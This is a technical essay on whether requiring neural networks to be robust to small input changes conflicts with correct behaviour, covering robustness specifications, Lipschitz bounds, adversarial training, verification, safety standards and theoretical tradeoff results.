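# When demanding smooth behavior from an AI system conflicts with correct behavior

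## What it means to demand smooth behavior

Engineers often require an AI system's output to stay the same, or nearly the same, when its input changes slightly. Cameras add noise to every frame, and an attacker can alter a few pixels, but neither should make a classifier mistake a car for an airplane. Machine-learning researchers treat this property as a central part of robustness, and they have developed many methods for training systems to have it and for proving that they do.

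Requiring smooth behavior conflicts with correct behavior wherever the right decision changes. A car should brake at some distance from an obstacle but need not brake slightly farther away. Near that point, a small change in the input can change the correct answer, so a system trained to ignore small changes will get some inputs wrong. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the requirement is. Some hold that correct behavior is itself smooth at the scales engineers care about, so any conflict comes from imperfect training. Others hold that robustness inherently reduces accuracy, or that the usual requirement is misstated.

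### Local robustness and the choice of distance

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his co-authors found that networks with high accuracy on test images gave confident wrong answers after changes too faint to matter to a person. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing requirements on neural networks, illustrates the finding with an altered handwritten 0 that a network classifies as a 5. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. To rule them out, an engineer needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must do. The engineer can then train the system to meet the specification, test it against the specification, or prove things about whether it complies.

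Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, write the usual specification as follows. Let κ be the classifier, v a given input, and ε (epsilon) a fixed distance, the radius. The classifier is locally robust at v if

for every input x: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε implies κ(x) = κ(v).

The formula requires the output to be the same everywhere inside a ball of radius ε around v. It compares the model's outputs only with each other, so a classifier that labels a cat "dog" throughout the ball is locally robust at that picture. To score a model, researchers therefore also use the true label, which is the correct answer for the input (in experiments, usually the one that most human judges give). Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, which some papers call "astuteness", is the share of test inputs for which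 the model gives the original input's true label everywhere within the radius. Attacks give only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

The double bars in the formula stand for a norm, which measures how far apart two inputs are. Three norms are common for images. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much. The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. The Vehicle tutorial uses images of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and an L∞ radius of 0.005. An attacker can then change all 784 pixels by 0.005 each, slightly more than one step on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files, and move the image up to 0.14 away in Euclidean distance. Turning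 a single black pixel white is a change 200 times larger than that L∞ radius allows, yet it falls within an L0 radius of 1. None of the three norms measures whether the picture still shows the same thing.

Local robustness concerns one input at a time, while global robustness requires local robustness at every possible input. If inputs vary continuously, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be globally robust. Any two inputs can be connected by a series of steps no longer than ε, and global robustness forbids the label to change on any step, so both inputs must have the same label. A classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, a set of inputs at which its output switches from one class to another, and it must fail the requirement close to that boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva, who count every point of the input space as a possible input, call efforts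 at robustness certification "necessarily futile". The argument above supports their claim for a guarantee with a fixed radius at every input, but it doesn't rule out guarantees at particular inputs well away from any boundary.

The model's decision boundary is distinct from the true boundary, where the correct answer changes. Training is meant to bring the two together. A robustness requirement pushes the model's boundary away from the inputs that engineers test, regardless of where the true boundary lies.

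### From smoothness to a guaranteed radius

A typical network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Call the lead of the chosen class over its nearest rival the margin, m. The label can change only where that lead falls to zero, and how soon this can happen depends on how steep the function is. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input; a small one means a smooth function. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, then moving away from v lowers it by at most L times the distance moved:

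m(x) ≥ m(v) − L · ‖x − v‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖x − v‖ is less than m(v)/L. Within that distance no rival can overtake, so m(v)/L is a radius inside which the label is certain to stay put. (If L bounds each class's score separately, the leader can fall while a rival rises, and the guaranteed radius halves to m(v)/2L.)

Izza and Marques-Silva describe a toy classifier whose input is a single number. Its training data are five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. Standard software fits the score 0.932x − 0.647, and the classifier outputs class 1 when that score is zero or more. It labels all five points correctly. The Lipschitz constant is the slope, 0.932. At the input 1, the score is 0.285, so the label is guaranteed not to change within 0.305 of that input. The input 0.7 is almost on the boundary, with a score of only 0.005, so its guaranteed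 radius is 0.0054.

Multiplying every score by ten would not improve robustness, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant would grow by the same factor. The margin has to be large relative to the slope, which is why engineers who want robustness often ask for smoothness. The bound can be very cautious for a deep network, since the steepest slope may occur far from the input being tested. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that instead estimates a local constant from sampled gradients. This estimate is more relevant to the input but lacks the bound's guarantee.

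A smooth score function still allows an abrupt change of label, because the label flips wherever the margin crosses zero. But a controller's policy, the rule that maps observed states to actions, may output a steering angle or a braking force directly. A Lipschitz bound on the policy then limits how sharply the action itself can vary from one state to the next.

### Training for robustness and proving it

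Adversarial training builds the requirement into learning. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce the average loss, a number that grows with the model's error on an example. Madry and colleagues (2017), whose formulation Dreossi and colleagues reproduce, instead choose θ to minimize the average, over examples (x, y), of the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all alterations δ within a permitted set such as an L∞ ball. In practice, the procedure searches for the alteration of a training image that most increases the current model's loss, usually in several small steps along the gradient of the loss, and then updates the weights on the altered image. The label y stays fixed during the search, so adversarial training treats every permitted alteration of x as having the same label as x, whether or not that label is correct.

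Certification tries to prove that no bad input exists, rather than searching for one. A verifier checks whether any point in the ball receives a different label. Some verifiers translate the network into logical or integer constraints and solve them exactly, which can take a very long time for a large network. Others compute bounds on the possible values layer by layer, which is faster, but loose bounds may leave the question undecided. A verifier can therefore return a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. In the Vehicle tutorial, the solver Marabou checks two images of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.005, using nine queries per image, one for each wrong digit, and proves both robust. The tutorial also has students raise the radius and watch the success rate fall, which its illustrative table shows dropping from 500 out of 500 images to none.

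### Who asks for smoothness

Verification researchers ask for smooth behavior because networks are being put into machines that can hurt people. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, Grese and Pasareanu note that networks in applications such as autonomous transport can make unsafe predictions on adversarial or unexpected inputs. A proof of local robustness shows that no such inputs exist within a stated neighborhood. They also describe targeted robustness, a narrower check that forbids only one particular change of output. In their example, a network predicts whether a driver will react slowly, moderately or fast. The verifier proves that no small alteration to the input changes the prediction from "fast" to "slow", but does not rule out other changes of output.

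Control engineers had reasons to demand smooth behavior before neural networks existed. Sensor readings jitter, and a policy with a steep response turns that jitter into rapid swings of a motor or brake, which wear out the machinery and make the ride unpleasant. Smoothness in the form of a Lipschitz condition also guarantees that the equations of motion have exactly one solution from a given starting state, and many proofs that a controlled system will settle down rely on this condition.

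The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) include the demand for smooth behavior in a joint standard on proving properties of neural networks, where they call it stability. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. (Control engineers use the word for a system's tendency to return to its resting state.) Developers who want to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must state a stability property. The standard recommends a stability criterion for any decision-making process that a network handles, such as classification. It also notes that engineers verify local robustness more often than global robustness because local robustness is easier to specify. Engineers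 need only pick a test input and a permitted change, such as rotating a picture of a car by up to five degrees.

The same clause includes a condition that is easy to miss. A stability criterion relies on prior information about the expected output, and it suits domains "where the expected answer is known to be similar". For a chaotic system, it is relevant only for comparing networks with each other. The condition excludes inputs near a true decision boundary, where the expected answers differ. Every decision-making process has such boundaries, so an engineer who follows the broad recommendation but ignores the condition will end up demanding the same answer on both sides of them.

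In aviation the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, addresses stability in a concept paper on machine learning, whose Issue 02 dates from March 2024. It defines a stable model by the formula

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε,

where δ limits the change in input and ε, unlike everywhere else in this subject, limits the change in output. For a model that outputs a number, such as a predicted rate of climb, this is a reasonable bound on how fast the prediction may vary. For a classifier, with ε smaller than the gap between two labels and x ranging over all inputs, it becomes global robustness, which only a constant rule can satisfy. EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant, and asks that the perturbations be representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. It also wants stability verified throughout those conditions, including at edge cases and "singular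 points", where a mathematical object stops being well-behaved. A jump in the correct action can be just such a point.

The EASA text is guidance for applicants and is still being revised. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, the method used to train many learned controllers, and to operations with no human present.

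### Two opposite errors

A model can respond wrongly to a small change in its input in two ways. It is oversensitive if it changes its output when the true label has not changed, such as by reading a slightly altered handwritten 0 as a 5. It is excessively invariant if it keeps the same output when the true label has changed, such as when a self-driving car keeps its speed even though an obstacle has just come within braking distance.

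The voting draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022) explains stability as not responding when the change in input is noise, and sensitivity as responding when the change is informative. A good system needs both. The published edition mistakenly reverses the note on sensitivity, describing a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts both the draft and the meaning of "sensitive".

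Local robustness guards only against oversensitivity. Dreossi and colleagues propose a general form meant to cover the many definitions of robustness. In it, an adversarial example must meet three conditions: the altered input belongs to a permitted set, it lies close enough to the original, and the model's behavior changes by at least a stated amount. None of these conditions involves the true label of the altered input unless an engineer writes it into the permitted set, which is one way to repair the requirement. The Vehicle tutorial instead states the assumption that "semantically" similar images belong to the same class, and then uses distance in pixels as a proxy for similarity of meaning.

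Robust accuracy is misleading when the ball around an input crosses the true boundary, because the correct answer then changes inside the ball. A model fails the test if it correctly changes its answer there and passes if it wrongly keeps the same one.

### A narrow class on a line

For example, suppose the input is a single number, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the radius is 0.1. The correct output is "brake" for inputs from 0 to 0.1 and "continue" for all others. It depends only on the current input, so braking is correct at 0.05 regardless of the previous reading.

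The correct rule has a clean accuracy of 100%. For robust accuracy, an input fails if the rule gives a different answer somewhere within 0.1 of it. Every braking input fails, because the braking band is only 0.1 wide and a step of 0.1 is enough to leave it. Inputs from −0.1 to 0 and from 0.1 to 0.2 also fail, because a step of 0.1 is enough to reach the band. The failures fill the interval from −0.1 to 0.2, which is 0.3 out of a total length of 2, or 15%, so the robust accuracy is 85%.

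The rule "never brake" is wrong on the band, which is 5% of all inputs, and right elsewhere. Its output never changes, so its accuracy is 95% whether or not inputs move. A more cautious rule that brakes from −0.1 to 0.2 answers "brake" throughout the ball around each input in the band, but it also brakes wrongly on twice as many inputs as the band contains.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of braking inputs answered correctly |
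|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule: brake from 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Never brake | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Cautious rule: brake from −0.1 to 0.2 | 90% | 80% | 100% |

No rule can exceed 95% robust accuracy. To be counted correct on the braking input 0.05, a rule must brake everywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. Every "continue" input in that stretch or within 0.1 of it then fails. These failures run from −0.15 to 0 and from 0.1 to 0.25, which is 15% of all inputs. The rest of the band, another 5%, also fails unless the rule brakes over a wider stretch, but widening the stretch makes at least as many additional "continue" inputs fail as it corrects in the band. The total failure rate is therefore at least 20%, and starting from a different braking input gives the same figure. A rule that always continues fails only on the 5% of inputs in the band. Maximizing robust accuracy therefore produces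 a rule that never brakes, and it avoids oversensitivity only because it responds to every input in the same way.

The result depends on the radius. At 0.01, the correct rule has a robust accuracy of 98%, well above that of "never brake". The two rules tie at 0.025, a quarter of the width of the band, and "never brake" scores higher at larger radii. The result also depends on the metric, because plain robust accuracy counts all errors equally. An engineer who gave a missed braking input twenty times the weight of a needless stop would not choose "never brake", and rare classes with such serious errors are common in safety work.

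A true boundary inside the radius does not always force this kind of sacrifice. Suppose the inputs and radius are the same, but the right answer is "continue" below 0 and "brake" from 0 upward. The correct rule again fails for all inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, so its clean accuracy is 100% and its robust accuracy is 90%, but no other rule has higher robust accuracy. To earn credit on both sides, a rule must answer "continue" throughout the ball around one input and "brake" throughout the ball around another. These balls cannot overlap, so their centers are at least 0.2 apart, and all the inputs between the closest such pair fail, which is at least 10% of the total. A rule that earns credit on only one side scores at most 50%.

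So the requirement can be impossible to satisfy near a boundary even when there is no tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. (If a gap wider than 0.2, twice the radius, separated the two classes, a rule could satisfy it at every input that occurs.) The correct rule ties for the highest robust accuracy with every other threshold between −0.1 and 0.1. All of them have a robust accuracy of 90%, but the ones at either end misclassify 5% of unaltered inputs. Clean accuracy is therefore needed to distinguish the correct threshold from the others.

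## The view that correct behavior is itself smooth

The correct braking rule loses robust accuracy because braking and non-braking inputs lie next to each other. If a gap separated them, a rule could switch its answer inside the gap, where no inputs occur, and never be wrong. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the classes in common image datasets are separated by gaps like this. A picture of a truck does not become a picture of a frog when every pixel changes slightly. The right label therefore stays constant around each real picture, and a classifier that matched it would be both accurate and robust. On this view, networks lose accuracy in robust training because the training methods are poor.

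### A robust classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues call a set of classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, which means the balls of radius r around two such inputs can touch but not overlap. They prove that for r-separated classes there is always a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at radius r, and they construct it from distances.

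Let X₁, …, X_C be the classes, where each class is the set of all inputs that can occur with its label. Write dist(x, Xᵢ) for the distance from x to the nearest member of Xᵢ. Each class gets the score

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Xᵢ) / r,

and the classifier outputs the class with the lowest score, which is simply the nearest class. The proof has three steps.

1. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much (the triangle inequality). Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
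2. Suppose x belongs to class y. Then f_y(x) = 0. Every member of every other class is at least 2r away, so all the other scores are at least 2.
3. A move shorter than r raises f_y to less than 1 and leaves every other score above 1. Class y still has the lowest score, so the label does not change.

(At a distance of exactly r, two scores can tie at 1 if the classes are exactly 2r apart.) The result is an instance of the guaranteed radius m/2L. Here the lead m is 2 and the Lipschitz constant L is 1/r, so the radius is r.

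In Izza and Marques-Silva's toy example, the classifier's boundary almost touched the training point 0.7. The nearest point of the other class is 0.4, so the classes are 0.3 apart and r is 0.15. If the five training points are the only possible inputs, the distance classifier puts the boundary at 0.55, and every point is robust to a radius of 0.15. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate on the five points, so the original classifier's lower robustness did not make it more accurate.

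### How far apart the images are

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how r compares with the radius that researchers use. Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each training image and each test image to the nearest training image of a different class. They used four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from ImageNet grouped into nine classes). The last column of the table gives r, which is half the smallest training distance.

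| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

r is larger than ε in every row, 1.5 times as large on SVHN and 18 times as large on Restricted ImageNet. The theorem therefore applies to these images at the usual radii.

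Yang and colleagues excluded a few images to get these figures. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images because one image appears twice, labeled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another very close pair includes an image with a plainly wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet they found three pairs of duplicates, each labeled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. With the contradictory duplicates left in, the separation is zero and no classifier can be perfectly accurate. Excluding them seems fair, since they are labeling errors rather than hard cases.

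A more serious worry is that the separation of a sample is weak evidence about the classes. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with random labels to check that images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes. The results confirmed this, with the smallest training distance falling from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. But both lower distances are still more than twice the usual radius, so the theorem also gives a perfectly accurate and robust classifier for CIFAR-10 training images with random labels. Part of the measured separation exists because any two photographs tend to differ strongly in at least one pixel, which is enough to make their L∞ distance large.

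Small samples can also show a gap between classes that actually touch. Under the rule from the end of the previous section, the classes "continue" (below 0) and "brake" (from 0 upward) touch at 0. Yet if inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and an engineer records ten at random, the nearest ones on either side of 0 will be about 0.36 apart on average, and the data will look separated at a radius of 0.1. With a thousand inputs, the average gap shrinks to 0.004. A single number is easy to sample densely, but a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and 50,000 images leave almost all of the space of possible images empty.

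Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole classes while their measurements concern samples. They reply that if very similar images of different classes exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those tests should still be possible. This defense is sound for benchmarks, which are unusually clean and, as Yang and colleagues note, mostly lack dogs that look like cats. It applies less well to a car approaching an obstacle, because the car passes through every distance on the way.

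### Why Yang and colleagues blame the training methods

If a robust and accurate classifier exists, perhaps ordinary networks cannot represent it. To rule this out for the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy, and the results on MNIST and SVHN were nearly as high. (All their robust accuracies come from attacks, so they are upper estimates.)

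They then compared six training methods without that advantage, including adversarial training and TRADES. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by β, to the ordinary loss for the largest change in output that an alteration within the radius can cause. They also estimated how steep each network was near the test images. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. Dropout, in the last row, is a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them.

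| Training method | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Estimated local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

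The robust methods make networks much smoother and nearly succeed on the training images, but they fail on new ones. With adversarial training, robust accuracy drops 50 percentage points between training and test images, and clean accuracy drops more than twice as much as it does with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff comes from poor generalization. Researchers have designed new loss functions for robustness, but they still use architectures and optimization methods tuned for plain accuracy.

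They cite dropout as evidence that better tools would help. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinarily trained network with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.7%, so dropout removed about half the loss in clean accuracy. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was smaller. For TRADES with β = 6, dropout narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images by 16 points, but 12 of those came from lower accuracy on the training images and only 4 from higher accuracy on the test images. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout slightly lowered robust test accuracy.

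On MNIST, the larger of two networks showed no tradeoff. Trained with TRADES at β = 6, it had a clean accuracy of 99.6%, slightly above the 99.5% from ordinary training, and a robust accuracy of 98.7%. The same method lowered the smaller network's clean accuracy by 1.7 points. These results support the claim that the conflict is avoidable, at least on easy data, but they also suggest that avoiding it takes a bigger model.

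Yang and colleagues contrast their result with a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict for an artificial distribution whose classes overlap. The two theorems are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about the data. But large generalization gaps do not show that training methods are the cause, since robust classifiers might need to be far larger, or need more data and computation than anyone has supplied.

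### A classifier that exists may be out of reach

The distance classifier assumes that the correct labels are already known. Computing dist(x, Xᵢ) for the class "cat" would require every picture of a cat that could ever occur. With only a training set, the same method gives the nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training image. That rule makes no errors on the training images, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its accuracy on new ones. The networks trained with access to the test images didn't have to generalize either. They show that a standard network can fit both sets of images robustly, which is a weaker result than predicting the test labels from the training set.

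Training can also fail to find a robust network even when one exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) addresses this possibility for gradient methods, which are used to train nearly all neural networks.

The most direct reply to Yang and colleagues concerns network size. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that a network with roughly Nd parameters can robustly fit N separated training points in d dimensions. But achieving low robust error on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when the two classes are well separated and a flat boundary divides them perfectly.

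The construction starts with a grid of points on a plane and moves each one a tiny distance off it, up for one class and down for the other, in an arbitrary pattern. Neighboring points are far apart, so the classes are well separated. A classifier that checks which side of the plane an input lies on is very simple and always right, but it is not robust, because a tiny change can move any input across the plane. A robust classifier must give each point's label to the whole ball around it, including the grid position it was moved from, so it has to reproduce the entire arbitrary pattern. In eleven dimensions, the plane has ten axes, and with ten grid positions along each, the pattern has ten billion entries.

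This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble it. Li and colleagues also consider data that lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. The required network size is then exponential in k rather than d. They cite work that compressed MNIST images from 784 numbers to about 10, so the network could be much smaller. Still, they conjecture that robust test accuracy drops because practical networks have limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. Yang and colleagues give the opposite explanation, and both explanations fit the measured generalization gaps.

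### How large a smooth model must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a lower bound on size that does not depend on a contrived dataset. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions, and that the labels contain some random noise. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

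L ≳ √(nd/p),

where the symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A model with about n parameters, enough to fit the labels at all, has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d. Bringing it down to a constant that does not grow with d takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

For the core of the proof, suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and consider one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of them stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property. A smooth function then cannot equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share, and the probability that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. The probability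 that any of them matches is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this condition gives the law.

About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth model to fit the data perfectly. One such model is essentially a lookup table. It stores all n inputs and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and places a small smooth bump of the right height at each input. For CIFAR-10, n(d + 1) is about 154 million.

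Bubeck and Sellke use the law to make an estimate they call highly speculative. They replace d with a smaller effective dimension because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The law then gives a requirement of 1 million to 10 million parameters for MNIST. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The estimate for ImageNet is 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models might not have existed yet because networks were too small.

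The law assumes that the labels are noisy. Without noise, a small smooth function might give exactly the right labels, and no lower bound on size would hold. The law bounds how large a model must be to memorize random errors smoothly, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the model reaches the noise level could remove the need for that size. So the law does not contradict the theorem for separated classes, which assumes that every label is correct. The law applies to image classification only if the hard part of the task behaves like noise, which Bubeck and Sellke suggest tentatively.

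Later work has relaxed other assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang, in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), drop isoperimetry, but their bound for general data lacks the factor d inside the square root. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, keeps that factor for a wider range of distributions than Bubeck and Sellke allowed, provided the model is not too large relative to the sample. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that common two-layer networks need about one neuron per training point, up to a logarithmic factor, to fit noisy labels smoothly, however large their weights.

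All of these results use the Lipschitz constant, which suits functions that output numbers better than functions that output labels, because rescaling a classifier's scores changes the constant without moving the decision boundary. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore measure class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that if a classifier fits its training labels clearly better than any classifier of its type could fit the whole population, its class stability is at most of order √(p/nd) when d is large. With about n parameters, the boundary must run close to typical inputs, and keeping it at a fixed distance takes about nd parameters. As before, the bound does not apply if the type includes a perfectly accurate classifier, as Yang and colleagues expect for benchmark images.

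Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of the training labels. Wider networks had higher class stability and higher test accuracy. The trend also held for networks built from step functions, whose scores are discontinuous. However, the networks were simple, and the fully connected ones reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Class stability is also an average, so it can be high even when many inputs are very close to the boundary.

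The number of parameters needed for robustness also depends on how large the radius is relative to the gap between classes. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) count the parameters needed to fit any N separated points robustly, as a function of the ratio of the radius to r. When the ratio is tiny, about √N parameters suffice, the same as without robustness. Their proof of this covers ratios below 1/(5N√d), which is about one in 14 million for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. As the ratio approaches 1, the number of parameters needed in the worst case also grows with the dimension.

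A large model is not automatically robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues showing that networks whose first layer stays random remain non-robust at any size. A smooth fit to the training data also does not ensure robust accuracy on new inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. In *Does Order Matter*, More, Das and colleagues (2026) prove that a sufficiently smooth model that fits noisy labels too closely must have a higher robust error on new data than on its training data. The model can match the noise in the labels it has seen, even when the inputs are slightly altered, but it cannot predict the noise in new labels.

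### The space between the images

The distance classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs in the gaps between classes. The theorem counts no errors there, because it assumes that unaltered inputs never fall in the gaps. Altered inputs do fall there, and for each one the theorem treats the label of the original image as correct.

On MNIST this is a strong assumption. The two closest training images of different digits are 0.737 apart. Averaging them pixel by pixel gives a faint overlay of both digits, 0.369 from each image and on the edge of both balls. A person might read it as the first digit, the second or neither. Just inside either ball, the theorem requires the label of the image at the center, whatever a person would see. If the true label has changed there, the classifier is excessively invariant, and its 100% robust accuracy counts the mistake as correct.

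The usual radius of 0.1 is much smaller than 0.369, so the assumption is safer at that radius. But the separation measurements cannot show the distance at which the assumption fails, because they compare only images already in the datasets. That distance depends on whether the inputs between those images have right answers of their own, which researchers have investigated by asking people to label altered digits.

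## The view that robustness costs accuracy by nature

Yang and colleagues showed that when classes are well separated, a classifier that is both accurate and robust always exists. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some other data no such classifier exists, no matter how much training data and computation are used. If the most accurate predictions come from combining many features that each weakly predict the label, and an attacker can reverse all of those features with a small change to the input, then a classifier that relies on them cannot withstand the attack.

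### One strong feature and many weak ones

The theorem is about an artificial problem with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η (eta) is a small positive number.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, which puts the mean of 0.03y three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

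An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the weak features have exactly the distribution of the opposite class. The sign of their average then gives the correct class only 0.13% of the time. The same attack cannot reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of at least 1.

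The theorem covers classifiers of every kind, not only averages. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at an L∞ radius of 2η or more is at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

To derive this, say that an input is in conflict when its strong feature points to one label and its weak features come from the distribution of the other. Let A be the classifier's error rate on inputs without a conflict, and let B be the share of conflicts in which it sides with the strong feature. On unaltered data the weak features always come from the true class, so siding with the strong feature in a conflict is an error. Conflicts make up a share 1 − p of the data, which gives

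clean error = pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ.

The attack reverses the weak features. An input without a conflict now has one, and the classifier keeps the right label only if it sides with the strong feature. An input that had a conflict now has all its features pointing to the wrong label, and the classifier is right only if it makes the kind of error that A counts. Therefore

robust accuracy ≤ pB + (1 − p)A.

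Multiplying the clean-error inequality by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB ≤ δp/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the left side is at least the bound on robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is therefore at most δp/(1 − p), which proves the theorem.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 9.5% |
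| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The second row shows why the bound is so steep. Conflicts make up only 5% of unaltered inputs, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. The attack creates conflicts in 95% of inputs, so the classifier's accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the accuracies in the last row.

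Tsipras and colleagues also prove that training can reach both extremes of this tradeoff. For a standard type of linear classifier, with the weak features made slightly stronger, minimizing the ordinary loss over the whole distribution gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Minimizing the adversarial loss gives 95% on both. Adversarial training works as intended here, and the gain in robustness requires the loss in clean accuracy.

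### Whether photographs resemble the theorem's data

Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this problem are not separated. A normal distribution can produce any value, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so any input could come from either class. They add that the bound requires a radius of at least 2η, which is the distance between a weak feature's means in the two classes. But the radii normally used for images are much smaller than the separation they measured between image classes. They conclude that the tradeoff in image classification is "not intrinsic".

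They are right that the radius matters, because the conflict arises only when the attacker can overwhelm the weak features. At a radius of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier in the example still has 97.7% robust accuracy and 99.87% clean accuracy.

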